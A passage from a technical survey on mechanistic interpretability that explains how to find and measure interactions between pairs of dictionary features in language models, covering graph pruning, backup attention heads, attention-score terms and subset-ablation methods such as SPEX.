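The ranking is far better than chance, since a random selection needed about 4,000 active features to match the top 100. But the top 200 features recover only about half the effect. Pruning doesn't distort the interactions measured among those 200, because the ablations run in the full model, but the discarded features could be involved in many interactions that go unmeasured.

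Chen and colleagues also test whether features just below the cutoff should be kept. For each one, they sample eight partners from the features safely above the cutoff and measure how much more each pair recovers together than the two features recover separately. If the median difference is positive, they raise the feature's score. With 50 features, this lowered the KL divergence from 0.91 to 0.82 on Gemma and from 1.33 to 1.22 on Llama, about as good as using 75 features without rescoring. With 100 features the reduction was 0.01, and with 200 or more there was none. The method is therefore of little use for pair measurement, where keeping several hundred features is feasible.

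The rescue step also treats negative interactions as zero, so they can't help rescue redundant features. One rescued feature on Llama, which responds to words that begin with J, had an interaction of 0.156 with a feature for given names and −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob". Only the interaction with the given-names feature counted towards its rescue.

### When interacting features look unimportant alone

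Apart from that rescoring, all these cuts score features one at a time in the intact model. They keep the right pairs only if features that interact strongly also have strong effects individually. This is usually true of conjunctions, because removing either feature destroys the joint effect. It is often false of redundant features, and such a cut would probably remove the two DNABERT-2 rows that are weak singly but strong jointly.

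Three small functions show the problem. In the first two, both features equal 1. In the third, $a$ equals 1 and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2a)$, so $b$ is 0 on the intact prompt and rises to 1 when $a$ is removed.

| Output | First-order attribution of $a$, $b$ | Loss from ablating $a$, $b$ alone | Pair term | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a + b - ab$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |
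| $a + b$, with $b$ a backup for $a$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, either feature alone is enough, so both single-feature scores are 0 for each feature. The pair term still detects the interaction, so a Hessian computed before pruning would find this pair, but one computed afterwards would not.

The backup in the third row, $b$, is harder to find because it is inactive on the intact prompt. It therefore never enters the list, and even if it did, its activation of 0 would make its pair terms 0. The interaction appears only if the model recomputes $b$ after each ablation. The score for $a$ also depends on the method used, since its first-order attribution is 1 but ablating it does not lower the output.

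Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that real dictionaries behave this way. They ranked features by patching each one separately, which took more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt. On average, only 185 features on Gemma and 255 on Llama had any effect. The top 200 features in this ranking should include nearly all of those with an effect on Gemma, yet they gave a KL divergence of 0.76. The top 800 in the gradient ranking gave 0.15, even though at least three quarters of them had no measurable effect when patched alone.

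Many features that have no measurable effect alone therefore seem to matter together. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation. Another possibility is that many tiny effects, each lost to rounding, add up without any interaction. A feature that is equally active on both prompts also has no effect when patched, because its value stays the same.

### Rescoring candidates after an ablation

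*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backup components by removing the leading ones first. Its main test uses the GPT-2 small circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, which includes three name mover heads and eight documented backups. Removing all three name movers lowers the difference between the two names' scores only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads take over.

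| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group alone accounts for about 11 or 12% of the score difference, but the two together account for half. If each group counts as one unit, the interaction between them is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits for every possible next token.
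2. Ablate each candidate alone and record the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the leading set $S$ and record the new logits.
4. With $S$ still removed, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. The method doesn't need gradients or a correct answer. For 141 candidate heads, it takes 284 forward passes per prompt. With 48 prompts, this took under six seconds on GPT-2 small, and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

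For an output that is a single number, the change in a candidate's effect is an interaction with its sign reversed:

$$\big[F(\text{without } S) - F(\text{without } S \text{ and } u)\big] - \big[F - F(\text{without } u)\big] = -I_{uS}$$

Here $I_{uS}$ is the interaction between candidate $u$ and the whole set $S$, including any effects that need three or more components. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on a component's activation, first derivative and single-ablation effect can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses a function of the same form as $a + b - ab$. The proof doesn't cover second derivatives, which do reveal the backup in that function.

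The next table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would give 0.5. The corrected gradient blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which reduces cancellation between paths.

| Score | Intact model | After removing name movers | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
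| Gradient times activation | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Comparing the two states matters much more than the choice between ablations and gradients. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately took twice as many passes and scored 0.927.

The ranking is still imprecise, with four of the eight backups in its top eight and about six in its top 20. The result also depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, output change and depth. Removing these sets gave an average score of only 0.40. Removing four unrelated heads along with the name movers lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.74, but removing just one of the name movers still gave 0.94.

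A much simpler score, which ranks heads by how closely their output sizes vary with those of the name movers, did nearly as well, reaching 0.93 without any ablation. However, all eight backups are in the last three layers, and among the heads in those layers it reached only 0.776, compared with 0.909 for co-ablation.

To test whether the selected heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the top eight heads at their intact outputs. The score difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the documented backups instead and 0.27 when they fixed eight random heads. The documented list is probably incomplete, because after the removal the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 in total, and that of the 133 other heads rose by 1.17.

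The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests of four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, the method selected heads to remove along with the leading induction heads. Removing its selections did more damage than removing random heads on all eight, but selections based on the corrected gradient on the intact model did slightly more damage on average.

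### Applying the method to dictionary features

Gong and colleagues worked mainly with attention heads and checked that the method also runs on groups of MLP neurons. Applying it to dictionary features would require several changes.

The biggest change is to rebuild the list of candidates after each removal. A dormant head is still on the list of heads, but a dormant feature has an activation of zero, so it is missing from the list of active features. After removing $S$ from the original model, the investigator should run the transcoders on the new MLP inputs and add every feature that has become active. These added features have no effect in the intact run, so step 2 can skip them. With TopK dictionaries, whose selection shifts easily, many of the added features may be incidental, so the investigator should decide which to keep by their measured effect.

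The original method looks for backups, so it ranks components by how much their effect grows when another component is removed. This ranking would put conjunctions at the bottom, because removing one partner eliminates the other's effect. To find interactions of both signs, the investigator should instead rank features by the absolute size of the change in their effect.

Most prompts have no previously mapped circuit, so researchers also have to choose which set of features to remove. Birardi and Paulo's results favour choosing features with a shared meaning over choosing the most influential ones. They tried to change the capital that Gemma-2-2B named by suppressing features for one state and amplifying features for another. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 state pairs when they grouped features by concept, and for 4.2% when they used the most influential features, matched for total influence.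 Amplification is a different intervention from ablation, so this is only indirect evidence about backups.

Scoring 5,000 features against the five groups in the Dallas graph takes about 30,000 forward passes, or five minutes at the assumed speed, because the measurements on the intact model are reused for every group. The gradient version needs one gradient for the intact model and one for each group, which together equal 12 to 18 forward passes. It can also score newcomers, since they are active once the group is removed. A sensible procedure would screen all features with gradients and then check the largest changes by ablation.

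### Choosing the cut and checking it

The compute budget for joint ablations determines how many features to keep. Ablating $n$ features singly and in every pair takes $n(n+1)/2$ forward passes, so a budget of $N$ passes allows about $\sqrt{2N}$ features. At 100 passes a second, fifteen minutes is enough for about 420 features.

Influence can fill most of those places, say three quarters. Single-ablation effects are a poor basis for this ranking because they miss redundant features. The remaining places should go to features that influence tends to overlook:

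- **Features with large Hessian rows.** Fifty products with random signs, computed before any pruning, estimate the row sizes of all 5,000 features for the price of 200 to 750 forward passes.
- **Features whose effect changes most after a group is removed.** These include backups that are inactive on the intact prompt.

The one-quarter share is a starting guess. It should increase if these features turn out to have many of the strongest interactions.

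Pruning can remove too many features even when the pruned model still predicts well. Chen and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "and" between two names. Their method kept this feature in a set of 100 but dropped it from a set of 50. Backup features are even easier to miss, because they contribute little or nothing on the intact prompt.

Gong and colleagues use a better test. They remove the leading components from both the full model and the pruned one, then compare how much the output drops in each. For GPT-2 small, the drops differed by 0.47 when the pruned model lacked the backups. Adding the top eight heads from co-ablation reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. A large gap is a clear warning that the list of heads is poor, but a poor list can also produce a small gap. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave the smallest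 gap, 0.18, but picked only one of the eight documented backups.

The most direct check is to test a random sample of the discarded features. With 200 features kept, ablating each of 50 sampled features jointly with each kept feature takes 10,000 passes, or 100 seconds. If none of the 50 has a strong interaction, up to 6% of the discarded features could still have one, which is about 280 out of 4,800. If some of the sampled features have interactions as large as the strongest among the kept features, the cut was too severe, and the investigator should keep more features and test a fresh sample.

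## Choosing which pairs to measure

Even with the graph pruned to 700 features, ablating every pair takes about 41 minutes per prompt, or 68 hours for 100 prompts. Ablating a shortlist of 5,000 candidate pairs takes about a minute per prompt. Every fast test for candidates relies on a guess about where interactions arise, such as at a shared target or a shared neuron, and misses those that arise elsewhere. Combining the top pairs from several tests is therefore safer.

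The simplest approach is to rank the features and measure pairs only among the highest-ranked ones. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) first measures each feature's interaction with all the other features treated as one block, then measures the 66 pairs among the top 12. With dictionary features, the first stage requires running the model with only one feature remaining, which is very unlike its normal operation. Interactions of opposite sign also cancel within the block. Ranking features by Hessian row sizes, estimated from random-sign Hessian-vector products, avoids both problems, but only for interactions that have a second derivative.

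### Pairs connected in the graph

The attribution graph suggests three kinds of candidate pair: two features that feed the same target, one feature that feeds another, and two features that enter the same attention score.

When two features have edges into the same target, the earlier edge formula already gives their interaction in the target's activation from those edges. This doesn't apply to the final output, because the frozen graph only adds up the contributions that reach it.

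Keeping only the pairs that share a target is a weak filter. Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. If 400 features have 20,000 edges between them, each has 50 incoming edges on average, which makes 1,225 pairs per target and 490,000 over all targets, counting repeats. The 400 features form only 79,800 distinct pairs, so most pairs could easily share at least one target. The pairs therefore have to be filtered with the formula, by ranking them on the size of their interaction at each target. This takes no forward passes.

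The rule assumes that the graph contains the place where the two effects meet. It misses pairs whose effects meet in an error term, since error nodes have no incoming edges. It also misses pairs whose effects meet only after several steps. Counting indirect paths would include these later meetings, but then almost every pair of early features would qualify.

If feature $i$ feeds feature $j$, the two form a chain like the one described earlier, and the graph already predicts their interaction. Suppose the edge between them is $A_{i \to j}$ and each unit of $j$'s activation adds $w_j$ to the output. As long as $j$ stays above its threshold, ablation with recomputation gives an interaction of $w_j A_{i \to j}$, the strength of the path from $i$ through $j$ to the output. A joint ablation of such a pair therefore adds little unless the prediction is in doubt, for example because removing $i$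 might switch $j$ off.

### Pairs in an attention score

An attention head scores each position it could attend to, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either the query side or the key side when the other is fixed. The term $a_i a_j\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$ from earlier is therefore exactly the interaction between a query-side and a key-side feature, provided the normalisation stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues split whole scores into such terms. The rest of each score comes from the bias and the dictionary's reconstruction error, in terms that contain at most one feature and so don't affect any pair.

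One of their examples is a text that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". In the relevant heads, a query-side feature for "Mary" interacts with a key-side feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms are weak. Kamath and colleagues don't give numbers for this, so suppose that a head works with vectors of two entries. After multiplying by the activations, let the query vectors be (2, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for the aunt-or-uncle feature, and let the key vectors at "Sue" be (1.5, 0) and (0, 2). The pair terms are the dot products:

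| Query-side feature | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

The score is 5. Removing the "Mary" feature on the query side, its partner on the key side, or both lowers it to 2. The interaction is 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3, which matches the table.

These terms take little compute because $W_{QK}$ has a low rank. The rank is at most the head dimension (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, 2026), which is 64 in GPT-2 small, so each feature needs only a short query vector and a short key vector per head. A 20-token prompt on GPT-2 small with 100 active features at each position and layer has 210 allowed pairs of positions and, across 144 heads, about 302 million terms. Computing them all takes roughly as much arithmetic as 20 forward passes. More than half of that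 goes to the query and key vectors, which the investigator can save and reuse for other prompts. Many recent language models use rotary position embeddings, which make $W_{QK}$ also depend on the distance between the two positions.

The lengths of the query and key vectors can narrow the search first, since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compute such vectors from the weights alone for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and find that features take part in attention most in the middle layers. However, they normalise each feature's direction separately, while the exact interaction term requires the normalisation from the actual prompt.

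A large term in the score may not matter for the output. This can happen for several reasons, each of which suggests a change to the ranking.

**Some terms change every score equally.** Adding the same amount to the scores of all key positions leaves the attention weights unchanged. The investigator should therefore subtract each term's average over key positions before ranking the terms.

**The softmax can create interactions that are absent from the score.** In the example, suppose that "Sue" competes with one other position, whose score is always 3. The attention weight on "Sue" is 0.88 with all features present, 0.27 without the "Mary" query feature, 0.50 without the aunt-or-uncle query feature, and 0.05 without both. The two query features therefore have an interaction of 0.16 in the weight, although they have none in the score. For "Mary" and its key-side partner, the interaction in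 the weight is 0.61. Ranking pairs by their interaction in the score finds this stronger pair but misses the two query features.

**Pair terms should be ranked separately for each head**, because a pair's effects in different heads could cancel in a total. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found some heads that attend to "banana" when the colour matches and others that attend to it when the colour doesn't match. The yellow-banana pair raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no.

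Many attention heads don't affect the behaviour under study. To find those that do, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, which they call its head loading. If an edge spans many layers, the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially. They avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the vectors between each pair of adjacent layers, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, this makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear.

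Even after this selection, several heads may do the same job. On a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10% of all heads to remove the behaviour. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that later heads had been compensating. Retraining a model for sparse attention can simplify the search. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, after such training, GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge's attribution. But those heads belong to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

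*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that attract attention can also differ from the information the head moves. In a multiple-choice question studied by Kamath and colleagues, a "correct answer" feature on the key side draws attention to option B, and the heads then carry the information that the option is B. The ordinary graph shows only what the heads carry, so a shortlist based on its edges would leave out the "correct answer" feature's role in the attention score. Attention therefore needs a separate search.

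This search can also use units other than dictionary features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides each head's weights into components and splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of those components.

### Features that drive the same neuron

Two features can also interact inside one of the original model's MLPs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure of this for crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose single set of features reconstructs a model's vectors at many layers. The measure is derived from the error that would result from letting only one feature drive each neuron.

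Let $c_v$ be the amount that feature $v$ adds to the input of a neuron. This is the feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction and the neuron's input weights. With bias $b$, the neuron's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(b + \sum_v c_v)$. Call the feature with the largest contribution in absolute value the dominant feature, and label it $i$. If only $i$ remains, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(b + c_i)$. The slope of ReLU never exceeds 1, so the error is at most

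$$\Big|\sum_{v \ne i} c_v\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{v \ne i} |c_v|$$

The neuron passes this error on through its output weights $w_{out}$. Each other feature $j$ therefore adds its own share to the bound, and that share is the interaction metric:

$$M(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_{out} \rVert}{N}\,|c_j|$$

The constant $N$ is the typical size of the model's vectors at that layer, which makes layers comparable.

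The metric is always positive and measures only the weaker feature's contribution, so it is not an interaction in the four-output sense. It does limit how large that interaction can be. ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so what $j$ adds to the neuron's output lies between 0 and $c_j$, whether $i$ is present or not. The interaction is the difference between two such amounts and can't exceed $|c_j|$ in size. A small metric therefore rules out a large interaction at that neuron, but a large one proves little, as these cases show (leaving out the output weights and $N$):

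| $c_i$ and $c_j$ | Bias | Metric | Interaction in the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | −2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Candidates that pass this test can be measured with the four-output formula at the neuron, with the other features' contributions included in the bias. For 700 features and the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, this takes at most about 750 million evaluations of a short formula, which a graphics processor can do quickly. The paper also derives an exact form for the two largest features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c_2)$, but omits the bias because it is the same for all features. Without the bias, this form gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 instead of 0.5 in the second row of the table.

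The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. To compare the metric with the Shapley-Taylor index, an established measure, the researchers removed different contributions at each neuron: the largest, the second largest, a random one, or all but the largest. They then repeated this with contributions defined by the index and found a similar pattern of damage. The computation the metric requires grows only in proportion to the number of features, while even a sampled version of the index was practical only with custom code that ran more than 100 times faster than the standard library. The comparison covers whole groups of contributions, so it doesn't establish that the two measures would rank individual pairs in the same order.

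The researchers also trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the non-dominant contributions. Without it, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60% while barely worsening reconstruction, or to 80% with a reconstruction loss about 20% higher.

To test whether the dominant feature was enough on its own, they kept only that feature at each neuron and token in the second layer. They measured performance by how much of the model's loss the reconstruction recovered, compared with removing all the layer's features. The dominant feature alone kept 10% of the full reconstruction's performance in the ordinary crosscoder and 63% in one with a moderate penalty. A penalty five times as strong halved the full reconstruction's performance. The penalised features remained about as easy to interpret. GPT-4o's explanations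 of them had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.92, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 without the penalty.

Training a dictionary this way could shorten the list of candidate pairs before anyone studies a prompt. Some of the reduction may come from features that have come to represent a conjunction, in which case the interaction has moved inside a feature. The metric also covers only MLPs, misses pairs at different token positions unless attention has already brought their contributions together, and doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron's output.

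### Pair terms learned by a dictionary

PolySAE, the dictionary by Koromilas and colleagues, learns pair terms during training. Its decoder adds the usual direction for each active feature, plus a vector for each pair and each group of three, multiplied by the product of the activations in that group.

The decoder computes weighted sums of the activations, typically 64, and squares each one. This avoids storing a separate vector for each of the 134 million pairs of its 16,384 features, which would be impractical. Squaring a sum creates products of pairs. If two features have activations of 1 and weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the square is 0.9² = 0.81, which consists of 0.25 and 0.16 from the features separately and 0.40 from the pair. The decoder then multiplies each squared sum by an output direction. In GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters. The method treats all pair effects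 as combinations of a small set of shared patterns, so its estimate may be poor for an isolated pair with an unusual effect.

The strength of a pair is the length of its vector, which can be computed from the decoder weights without a forward pass. Among the 10,000 most active features in the GPT-2 dictionary, 292,361 of about 50 million pairs (0.6%) had a non-negligible strength. At the same rate, 700 active features would have about 1,400 candidate pairs. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs on whether they matched the combined meaning of their two features, and 12% scored above 0.9.

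These strengths had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often two features are active together, so they contain information that counting co-activations would not provide. Counting is also a poor rule for choosing pairs because it misses inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if one feature consistently prevents another from activating, the two will never be active together.

A pair that helps reconstruct a vector may still have no effect on the output. Let $b$ be the vector that the decoder adds for a pair, and let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the output with respect to the reconstructed vector. Ignoring groups of three and each feature's own square, the second derivative for features $i$ and $j$ is

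$$\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j} = g^\top b + (d_i + a_j b)^\top H\,(d_j + a_i b)$$

If $b$ is perpendicular to $g$ and the rest of the model is linear, the output has no interaction, however large $b$ is. Even if $b$ is zero, so that the decoder only adds, the curvature $H$ in later layers can make the interaction large. PolySAE's training measures neither $g$ nor $H$.

Ma and colleagues provide indirect evidence that how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations is separate from how its features act jointly. They compared six sparse autoencoders at one site in Gemma-3 1B and used the effects of single features to predict whether removing a combination would raise or lower the output. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the predicted direction was wrong, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks. A measure of how far the combined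 effects departed from the sum of the single-feature effects had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with how often the direction was wrong.

Koromilas and colleagues tested their features on the output by adding the directions of two features, such as "Canada" and "oil", to GPT-2's internal vectors and checking whether a related word, such as "Keystone", became more likely. The related word moved up the ranking of next words in 230 of 324 cases. But they added the two ordinary directions, $d_i + d_j$, rather than the pair vector $b$, so the result shows that PolySAE's single features are useful for steering, but not whether its pair strengths predict interactions in the output.

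PolySAE decodes one layer at one token position, so it can't supply candidate pairs that span positions. Its features also differ from those of the transcoders in an existing graph, and matching the two sets would introduce further errors.

### Targets close to their thresholds

Derivatives miss the interactions that arise in the frozen graph when a target feature switches on or off, but the target's distance to its threshold can reveal them. Li calls this distance the feature's margin, and a feature is active when its margin is positive. With ReLU, the margin is the preactivation, and with JumpReLU, it is the preactivation minus the threshold. In a TopK dictionary, the threshold is a cutoff that depends on the other features' preactivations.

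Suppose a JumpReLU target has a threshold of 1. Two sources each add 0.6 to its preactivation in the first three rows below and subtract 0.6 from it in the last row.

| Preactivation | Margin | Activation with both sources | Without either one | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 |
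| 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

If the target stays active in every run or inactive in every run, the interaction is zero and the pair can be discarded for that target. When both sources support an active target, only pairs whose edges add up to more than the margin remain. The graph already contains these numbers, so the check needs no forward passes.

The case in the last row is harder to find because the target is inactive on the intact prompt and has no node in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a real example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known names suppress features for "can't answer". They found it by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented name, and suggest searching more generally for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

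Pairs require a search for features that are two ablations away. The investigator can get the data from the single ablations:

1. Record the preactivations of all features on the intact prompt, and list the inactive ones closest to their thresholds.
2. Ablate each of the 700 retained features alone, and record how much the preactivation of each listed feature changes.
3. Add the two changes for every pair, and keep the pairs for which the sum takes a listed feature over its threshold.

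This takes 700 forward passes, which the later pair measurements need anyway. For 10,000 listed features, the changes occupy 28 megabytes.

The size of the change matters as much as the margin. Li tested which features of a TopK dictionary would switch on when one feature in the previous layer is ablated. When the number of features that would switch on was given, picking those with the smallest margins was right 43% of the time, and combining the margin with the predicted change was right 85% of the time. The features with the largest predicted increases almost never switched on.

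These crossings matter more in some dictionaries than in others. In the public TopK dictionaries, when an ablation changed which features were selected, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a ReLU dictionary, where an activation rises gradually from zero, they accounted for only 5%. Li did not test JumpReLU, but its activations also jump at the threshold.

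Predictions made by adding up separate changes are less accurate when both features are ablated. On the dictionaries that Li trained, the median error of the predicted activations was 5% of the true change after one ablation and 29% after two. Pairs that fall slightly short of a threshold are therefore worth keeping, along with those that cross it.

Crossing a threshold in a dictionary may also have little effect on the model, because the model's own MLPs don't contain that threshold. In Li's test on subject-verb agreement, the features that switched on accounted for only 8% of the change in the output. An investigator who wants to know how the selected pairs affect the output still has to ablate them in the original model.

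## Estimating interactions from random subset ablations

In subset ablation, the investigator keeps a random subset of the features, removes the rest, records the output, and repeats this many times. A statistical model fitted to the results then estimates how much each feature and each pair contributes. The method needs no derivatives and, unlike the tests for candidate pairs, no guess about where two effects meet.

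### Fitting single and pair terms

Let $x_i$ be 1 if a run keeps feature $i$ and 0 if it removes it. The simplest useful model is

$$\hat F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

Applying the four-output formula to $\hat F$ leaves only $\beta_{ij}$, so this coefficient is the model's estimate of the interaction. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. As the number of runs grows, $\beta_{ij}$ approaches the pair's average interaction over all combinations of the other features, if every feature has an even chance of being kept.

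Least squares needs at least as many runs as coefficients:

| Features | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 16 | 137 |
| 200 | 20,101 |
| 700 | 245,351 |
| 1,000 | 500,501 |
| 5,000 | 12,502,501 |

Sixteen features, the number in a study of dictionary features by Ma and colleagues, are easy to handle. But each count in the table is also the number of runs needed to ablate every feature and every pair directly, so plain least squares saves no runs over exhaustive joint ablation. Memory also runs out, because the standard solution for 1,000 features uses a matrix of 250 billion numbers, or about a terabyte.

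Far fewer runs can be enough if most coefficients are close to zero. The LASSO, a common method for such problems, penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero. In theory, finding $k$ large terms among $N$ candidates takes a number of runs proportional to $k \log(N/k)$. For 100 large terms among 500,501, that is about 850 runs times a constant that depends on the noise. The LASSO still has to list every pair, which is feasible for 700 features but awkward for 5,000.

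Much of the noise comes from the other features, whose effects vary from run to run. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the output across subsets, a simple average over $m$ runs estimates an interaction with a standard error of about $4\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 runs, this is 0.04. Among the 244,650 pairs of 700 features, one or two with no interaction would by chance have an estimate of about 0.18. Fitting all terms together reduces the error, because only the variation left unexplained by the fit counts as noise.

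A technique from industrial experiments also helps separate pairwise interactions from single-feature effects. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a review of methods for finding the few variables that matter, describes foldover designs, which follow each run with its mirror image. Here, the second run would remove every feature the first run kept and keep the rest. Averaging the two outputs cancels the single-feature effects, while a pair's contribution still depends on whether its two features are kept or removed together.

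### SPEX: finding large terms without listing pairs

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the pairs by writing the output in another form. If $S$ is the set of kept features, any output equals a sum over sets $T$ of features:

$$F(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, c_T$$

This is the Fourier expansion of a function of subsets. The term for $T$ changes sign whenever one feature in $T$ switches between kept and removed. A pair's average interaction over all combinations of the other features is four times its coefficient, $4c_{ij}$.

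Suppose there are eight features and the output is $4x_3x_6$, which is 4 if a run keeps both features 3 and 6, and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero coefficients are 1 for the empty set, −1 for each of the two features, and 1 for the pair. An investigator who knows none of this can find the pair as follows:

1. Give each feature a random label of two binary digits. Suppose that feature 3 gets 10 and feature 6 gets 01.
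2. Make four runs: keep nothing, keep the features whose first digit is 1, keep those whose second digit is 1, and keep those whose digits differ.
3. Add the first and last outputs, subtract the middle two, and divide by 4. The result is the sum of the coefficients of all sets whose labels combine to 11. (Labels combine digit by digit, with 1 and 1 giving 0.)
4. Repeat the four runs with one feature flipped, so that each run removes it if it was kept and keeps it if it was removed. The result changes sign if the feature belongs to the set.

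| Flipped feature | Keep nothing | First digit 1 | Second digit 1 | Digits differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +1 |

Only features 3 and 6 change the sign, so they make up the set, and their interaction is 4 × 1 = 4. This took 36 runs, only one fewer than the 37 coefficients of a full pair model. But with 1,000 features, it would take 4,004 runs instead of 500,501.

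SPEX reduces the number further by flipping groups of features instead of single ones. For about 1,000 features, 55 group flips are enough. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The pattern of sign changes encodes the set, and decoding it can often recover the set even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.

Real outputs have many large coefficients, and two of them may fall into the same sum. SPEX therefore uses longer labels, usually of eight digits, which give 256 separate sums. It also repeats the procedure with three independent labellings. When it identifies a coefficient in one labelling, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the others, which may leave another coefficient alone in one of those sums.

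The total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs for 1,000 features, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. By the same formula, 5,000 features would take 50,688 runs. Below about 265 features, ablating every pair takes fewer runs than this method.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on parts of the prompt. They masked words in film reviews (sentiment) and reading-comprehension passages (DROP), and sentences in Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). They used DistilBERT for sentiment and Llama-3.2-3B for the other two tasks. The scores below are the share of the output's variance that each fitted model explained on new random masks.

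| Task and number of inputs | Single terms | All single and pair terms | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.48 | not feasible | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

Pair terms account for most of the improvement over single terms wherever a full pair model was feasible. Kang and colleagues suggest fitting a LASSO directly to the Fourier terms when there are few enough of them. That approach is probably the better starting point for a graph pruned to a few hundred features.

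The scores measure how well a model predicts outputs across random masks, not whether each interaction is right. Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for each HotpotQA answer, and SPEX recovered more of them than the competing methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are flat lists, which don't show how the marked sentences combine, and that the tests cover only a handful of datasets.

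### ProxySPEX: learning the terms with trees

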